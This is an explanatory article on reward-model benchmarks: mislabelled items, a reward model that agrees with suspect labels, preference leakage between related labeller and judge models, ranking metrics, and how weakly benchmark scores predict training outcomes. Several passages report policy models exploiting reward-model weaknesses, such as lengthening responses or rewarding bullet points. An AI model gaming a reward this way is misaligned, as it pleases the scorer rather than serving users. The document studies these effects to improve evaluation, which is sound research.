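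The result is different when a model tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller. Let $h$ be the share of wrong labels that the model agrees with. It gains $he$ from pairs it judged wrongly and loses $(1-h)e$ on pairs it judged correctly, so its score is

$$s = a + (2h - 1)e$$

A model that agrees with more than half of the wrong labels scores above its true accuracy. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that a model with a true accuracy of 80% agrees with 80% of those wrong labels. It scores 86%. A better model, with a true accuracy of 85% and independent mistakes, scores 78%. Adding more items labelled the same way would not correct this ranking, because the wrong labels would still raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

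### The reward model that agreed with 78% of suspect labels

Land and Bikel measured how often each reward model agreed with the labels the audit had flagged as wrong. Most reward models, like the general models, showed no particular tendency to agree with them. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a high scorer on RewardBench 2, which agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers.

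For pairs, the formula gives an advantage of $2 \times (0.78 - 0.38) \times e$, or $0.8e$, over a peer with the same true accuracy. If all the flagged labels in RM-Bench were wrong, $e$ would be 6.5% and the advantage would be about five points. The Skywork model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, and a model of the same size trained on the same data scored 82.6%. Agreement with wrong labels could explain at most about half of that difference.

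Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's training data may have accidentally included benchmark items or closely related ones. Or its developers may have tuned their data and model choices to public benchmarks, which would reward agreement with the labels even when the labels are wrong. They stress that a high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate and does not prove contamination. Skywork has not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not check it for overlap.

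Before the audit, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they tried to prevent contamination. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They removed every pair that shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and both responses for shared sequences as short as five, had a language model examine the matches, and found no further contamination.

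These checks should catch copied text, but they could miss a paraphrased prompt. They also can't detect training pairs labelled by the same faulty rule as a benchmark. As for whether the model was tuned to the benchmarks, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that they chose between versions of it by accuracy on their own human-verified data. But they also tracked average scores on public benchmarks as the dataset grew, so they could see which changes raised those scores.

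The other models in the series make the result harder to explain. All eight were trained on the same 26 million pairs. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen version average 77.1 and 77.8 over seven benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama version averages 85.8 and the Qwen version only 79.3. If the shared data contained benchmark items, the Qwen version should have benefited too, unless it memorised less. Measuring how often all eight models agree with the suspect labels would help show whether the cause is in the data or in the one model.

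The agreement could also be innocent. The audit flags a label because strong models reject it, so a reward model that was right where those models were wrong would agree with many flagged labels. RM-Bench supplies 374 of the 503 preference items with scores above 0.05, and its rule is to rank a correct response above a more detailed one that contains an error. A reward model that had learned to favour correctness over detail would follow that rule more consistently than the general models, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues present resistance to style as one of their model's strengths. Land and Bikel could test this explanation by reporting agreement separately for each cause of error. High agreement with labels copied from faulty answer keys would be more suspicious, because good judgement would not lead a model to agree with them.

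An experimental version of the model, trained on additional pairs whose labels the developers had reversed, scored 93.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. The audit flagged about 13% of those comparisons, averaged over the four topics. If four fifths of the flagged labels are wrong, a model that always picked the better response would score about 90%, or slightly more if some of those labels are only debatable. The experimental version scored higher, so it probably agrees with many of the suspect labels too.

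On DeepResearch RewardBench, a newer benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 61.6% and the 3-billion-parameter version 59.8%, so the larger model's lead shrank from almost nine points on the public benchmarks to less than two. The lead would shrink like this if the larger model had been fitted too closely to the public benchmarks. But research reports are very long and unlike most preference data, and all the dedicated reward models did poorly on them.

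### When the labeller and the tested model are related

A reward model can learn a labeller's mistakes without being trained on the benchmark. If one language model labels both the benchmark and the reward model's training data, the same errors will appear in both, and the benchmark will score the reward model as correct when it repeats them.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a closely related problem, in which one language model writes training data for a student model and a judge model related to the writer then scores the student. The writer and judge may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured the students they were related to, and the researchers found this bias harder to detect than other known biases of judge models. Applying the result to reward-model benchmarks is an inference,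 since the study tested only judges scoring students, but the mechanism should be much the same.

Preference leakage differs from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or text that resembles it. Wang and colleagues mention both problems when explaining why they collected human preferences for HelpSteer3. They write that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. They also argue that RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 chose the better response for some of the Chat Hard prompts.

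Wang and colleagues give no figure for this advantage, but the audit allows a rough estimate. GPT-4's ratings determined the labels of 45 Chat Hard items taken from MT-Bench, including the one about business etiquette in Japan. Eight of the 45 (18%) had suspicion scores above 0.05, compared with 4 to 7% of items in the other Chat Hard subsets. A reward model that agreed with all eight labels would score less than two points higher on Chat Hard, and less than half a point higher overall, than one that rejected them all. The audit may have missed errors that today's strong models share with GPT-4, but with only 45 items, the effect on the overall score can't be large.

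The two models that scored highest on pairs of reports in DeepResearch RewardBench both had ties to the labelling. GPT-4.1, which came first, had a small part in it. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which came second with 87.5%, is from the same family as K2-Thinking, which helped to filter the labels. In their reply to the charge of circularity, Liu and colleagues name GPT-4.1 as the only tested model involved in the labelling and don't consider models from the same family. Shared errors are at most part of the explanation for the two models' lead, since both fell behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models on groups of three reports.

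Liu and colleagues also point to the dedicated reward models, which they say share no training data with the judges. This is doubtful for the Skywork models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges for DeepResearch RewardBench, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues list it among the models that labelled Skywork's training pairs. The connection doesn't seem to have helped the Skywork models much, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama version got only 68.1% of the benchmark's pairs right.

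Builders can test for circular labelling by having an unrelated judge relabel a sample and checking whether the ranking of the reward models changes. But unrelated judges are becoming hard to find. Skywork's list of labelling models also includes systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Its human annotators could consult language models too, although they had to make the final decision themselves. Almost any capable judge is therefore related to the models that helped label the reward model's training data, so independent labels have to come from people who worked without a model's help.

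## Turning labels into a score, and what the score predicts

Pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy measure how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected ones, regardless of how it orders the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the responses, including the mediocre ones, so several benchmarks also measure how well a reward model ranks a whole set. Each of these metrics needs different labels, and the best reward model can differ from one metric to another.

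### Scoring a whole ranking

Suppose that experts rank four responses to a prompt A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and that three reward models put them in these orders:

| Reward model | Its order | Best response first | Full order correct | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, C, B, D | Yes | No | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Second | B, A, C, D | No | No | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
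| Third | A, D, C, B | Yes | No | 3 of 6 | 0 |

Full-ranking accuracy gives credit only for a perfect order, so all three fail. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, gives partial credit. If a reward model orders $n_c$ pairs correctly and $n_d$ pairs incorrectly, then

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}$$

Tau is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random orders. The first and third reward models have the same best-of-4 accuracy, and the first and second have the same tau. A developer who only wants the best of several responses should care more about the difference between the first and second models than about the difference between the first and third.

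Liu and colleagues use full-ranking accuracy for the groups of three and four reports in DeepResearch RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were about equally good at finding the best of four reports (81% and 79%), but Gemini got the full order right only 31% of the time, compared with 61% for Qwen. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since there were only 33 groups of four and Gemini was slightly better at fully ordering groups of three.

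Full-ranking accuracy needs a correct label for every neighbouring pair. If each of the three neighbouring pairs in a group of four had an independent 10% chance of being reversed, 27% of groups would have a wrong reference order, and a perfect reward model would score 73%. Best-of-4 accuracy needs only the best response to be labelled correctly.

Kendall's tau also works when some pairs have no label. In the earlier kettle example, A beats B, C and D, and B beats C, but D has no label against B or C. A reward model that ranks them A, D, B, C gets all four labelled pairs right, so its tau is 1. If one of the four labels were wrong, the same ranking would get 0.5.

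*IF-RewardBench* uses a version of tau that adjusts for tied scores. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 0.609, and people scored 0.755. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so these scores correspond to ranking about 80% and 88% of pairs correctly. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the people had a checklist of the constraints and judged them one at a time. When judge models compared whole responses without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and GLM-4.6 from 0.422 to 0.270. The best dedicated reward model, which also had no checklist, scored 0.133, or about 57% of pairs.

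### Several right answers and tied scores

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model has no good reason to prefer one of them strongly. For such prompts, Malik and colleagues combine two tests into a weighted score. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. If $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $r$ the reward model's score, the second test is

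$$\min_{R} r - \max_{W} r > \max_{R} r - \min_{R} r$$

Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, brown 1.9 and grey 0.4. The gap between green and brown is 0.7 and the spread between red and green is 0.4, so it passes both tests. If green had scored 2.0 and brown 1.8, the order would still be right, but the gap would be 0.2 and the spread 1.0. A language model trained on those scores would gain five times as much reward by switching from green to red as by switching from brown to green, so its answers would become less varied with little gain in accuracy.

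This metric requires a right-or-wrong label for every response, and the right responses must be equally good. If one right response is labelled wrong, even a perfect reward model will fail the item.

Ties in the reward model's own scores need a rule too. When a judge model rates responses from 1 to 10 and the correct one ties for the highest rating, Malik and colleagues award half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which is what a random choice among the tied responses would earn on average. Liu and colleagues give credit only if the best report scores higher than every other. A judge that ordered half of the pairs correctly and tied on another fifth would score 60% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Judges that rated research reports separately may therefore have done poorly partly because of how the benchmark counts ties.

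### Showing the responses in both orders

A judge model that compares responses, unlike a dedicated reward model, has to read them in some order, and it may favour a response because of its position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this position bias among the known weaknesses of generative reward models. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the reports, judge models' results changed by up to seven percentage points.

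Suppose a judge decides 70% of pairs correctly from their content and picks the first response in the other 30%. It scores 100% if the correct response always comes first and 70% if it always comes second. Frick and colleagues randomise the positions for judge models, which would give this judge 85% on average. With 1,000 pairs, chance would still move its score by almost a point in either direction. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results takes twice as many judgments, but it gives exactly 85% and shows that the judge changed its verdict on 30% of pairs.

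Four responses have 24 possible orders, which is too many to run for every item. Rotating the list four times puts each response in each position once and needs no extra labels.

### Predicting best-of-N results

A benchmark score is useful if it predicts what happens when developers use the reward model. Checking this with best-of-N selection takes less compute because it requires no training. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' average results on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 predicted the results best. The Focus and Ties parts were among the weakest predictors, probably because the seven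 tests don't measure those skills directly.

The correlation is high partly because the reward models ranged from very bad to very good. Malik and colleagues also publish best-of-16 results for nine decent reward models that they later used in training. Among these, the correlation is about 0.7, and without the lowest scorer it falls to about 0.35. A lead of a few points on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will pick better responses. The choice of language model also mattered, because the stronger ones they tried got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

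Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *RMB* with the best of five responses and four outside tests. They compared how the reward models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on those tests. RMB's scores correlated positively with the test results, and its best-of-N items generally predicted them better than its pairs did. The original RewardBench predicted them poorly.

RMB's format and its use of prompts from real users are more likely explanations for its advantage than better labels. GPT-4 produced the labels, and on a sample of helpfulness pairs, people agreed with 75.4% of them, almost the same as the 74.8% for RewardBench. The researchers also tried giving more weight to items on which two large models voted consistently, but this didn't improve the predictions, possibly because consistent votes only identify easy items.

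*IF-RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-8 results in instruction following than earlier benchmarks' scores do. Fifteen judge models chose among responses to 300 new instructions, and people checked how many constraints the chosen responses met. The comparison somewhat favours *IF-RewardBench*, because people used the same checklist procedure for the benchmark and for the outcome. Any annotator habit, such as overlooking a type of violation, would affect both and raise the correlation.

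*Personalized RewardBench* also claims to predict best-of-N and reinforcement learning results better than two alternatives. But its rank correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the alternatives. All of these values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models, for which a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

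### Seventeen training runs

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the language model keeps changing in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. These are seven of the runs:

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
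|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

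The benchmark did identify the worst reward models, which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Above that level, its scores predicted little. Nine reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, and those with higher scores did not produce better ones.

The reward model in the last row had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but the language model trained with it hardly improved. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's lineage, meaning the earlier model it was built from. The second and sixth rows make a fair comparison because their reward models had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The one built from Llama scored 9.5 points higher on RewardBench 2, but training with it led to a result 3.1 points lower. Weakening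 the penalty for drifting from the original language model did not remove the gap. Training prompts also mattered. The reward model in the fifth row came from the right lineage, but its training data had different prompts from those used in PPO.

Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same base model, so the later stages of training alone can make a reward model unsuitable. But every run trained the same language model, so we can't tell whether the match between reward model and language model matters or whether reward models built from Llama give poor results with any language model. To find out, we would need runs that train a Llama model with the same reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

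### Asking people about the trained models

Frick and colleagues measured the outcome with human votes instead of tests. They used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, in which the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses and the language model then learns from pairs of them. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena without revealing which was which, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

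The model trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did worst, with 1172. On the Arena's scale, the first would win about 56% of votes against the second. Without this training the model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models, all of which score well on RewardBench, brought no improvement. Among these top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse outcomes.

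PPE's own scores reached a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics and categories, which makes a high correlation more likely to turn up by chance. The benchmark's preference pairs also came from Chatbot Arena, so the same kind of voter supplied both the labels and the outcome.

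Of the metrics compared, plain accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the outcome best. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models predicted almost nothing, probably because errors on single responses average out in such a ranking but still affect training. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. In RMB, the ten best reward models tended to rank in opposite orders for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57, which is another reason to look beyond the average.

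InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than Llama but still produced the third-best result. The lineage effect may therefore be weaker with DPO. DPO trains on responses fixed in advance, so the language model can't drift towards new ones that the reward model misjudges.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Newer studies find the same weak link between accuracy and training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls RewardBench a useful proxy but reports that higher scores on it did not always lead to better results on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

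In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. One response is kind and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge that picks the kind response because of its bullet points is scored as correct on a benchmark, but in training it will reward bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each label and checked whether the reward models' explanations matched it. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a mismatched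 explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

Across the study's seven reward models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results, while a score that required both the right verdict and a matching explanation reached 0.92 to 0.96. These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B, whose training run failed. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score is still the better predictor, but the claim that accuracy predicts almost nothing depends on that one run.

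The stricter score also needs a correct reason for every label. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini received the label and wrote a justification for it, so if the label was wrong, Gemini would have argued for the wrong response. HelpSteer3 is a better source because its annotators wrote their own reasons.

### The spread of scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses a language model is likely to write. They prove that if $V$ is the average variance at the start of training, the time the language model needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$.

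Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate because they score the good answer higher, but the variances of their scores are 0.000025 and 0.16. The second variance is 6,400 times larger, so, all else equal, the minimum training time is about 19 times longer with the first reward model.

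Developers normally rescale scores, which would fix this example. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model's scores vary widely across answers the language model rarely writes but are nearly equal for the answers it usually writes. Language models can therefore learn at different speeds from the same reward model. This might explain part of the lineage effect, though Malik and colleagues did not test it.

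Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. The proof uses a simplified language model in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately. In experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model with a wider spread of scores sometimes gave better results than the true reward. A wide spread isn't enough by itself, since an inaccurate reward model with a wide spread will quickly train the language model to do the wrong things. Developers can measure the spread without labels, but they need responses from the language model they plan to train.

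Best-of-N selection depends only on which response the reward model scores highest, so a narrow spread of scores does no harm. This is one reason a benchmark can predict best-of-N results well but training results badly.

### Which failures better labels would fix

Random label errors mostly shrink the gaps between reward models' scores, so they can't explain why nine reward models with very different scores worked equally well for training. But if some reward models make the same errors as the labels, the benchmark could predict training results less accurately.

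The original RewardBench is a plausible case. It contains wrong labels and the answer-box clue, and developers had been competing on it for months when Frick and colleagues found that its top-scoring reward models were poor at training language models. Removing the suspect items and recalculating the correlation would show how much of the failure those items caused.

The reward models built from Llama failed for a different reason. Their high benchmark scores reflected a real ability, since they picked better responses than the other reward models in best-of-16 selection, mostly on tests with known answers. Correcting labels would not have revealed that they would work poorly for training Tulu.

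RRM-32B's labels could also all have been correct, since a correct verdict scores the same whatever the reason for it. Different items would help more than better labels. For example, if the kind response had no bullet points and the clinical one did, a judge that relied on bullet points would choose the wrong one.

When a reward model has a high benchmark score but training with it fails, a developer can narrow down the cause by having it choose among several responses from the language model to be trained, and asking people who haven't seen its scores for those responses to check the choices. If it chooses badly, its benchmark score may come from wrong labels, surface clues or prompts unlike the developer's own. If it chooses well, the developer should look at the spread of the scores it gives, its lineage and the kinds of response that training has made more common.
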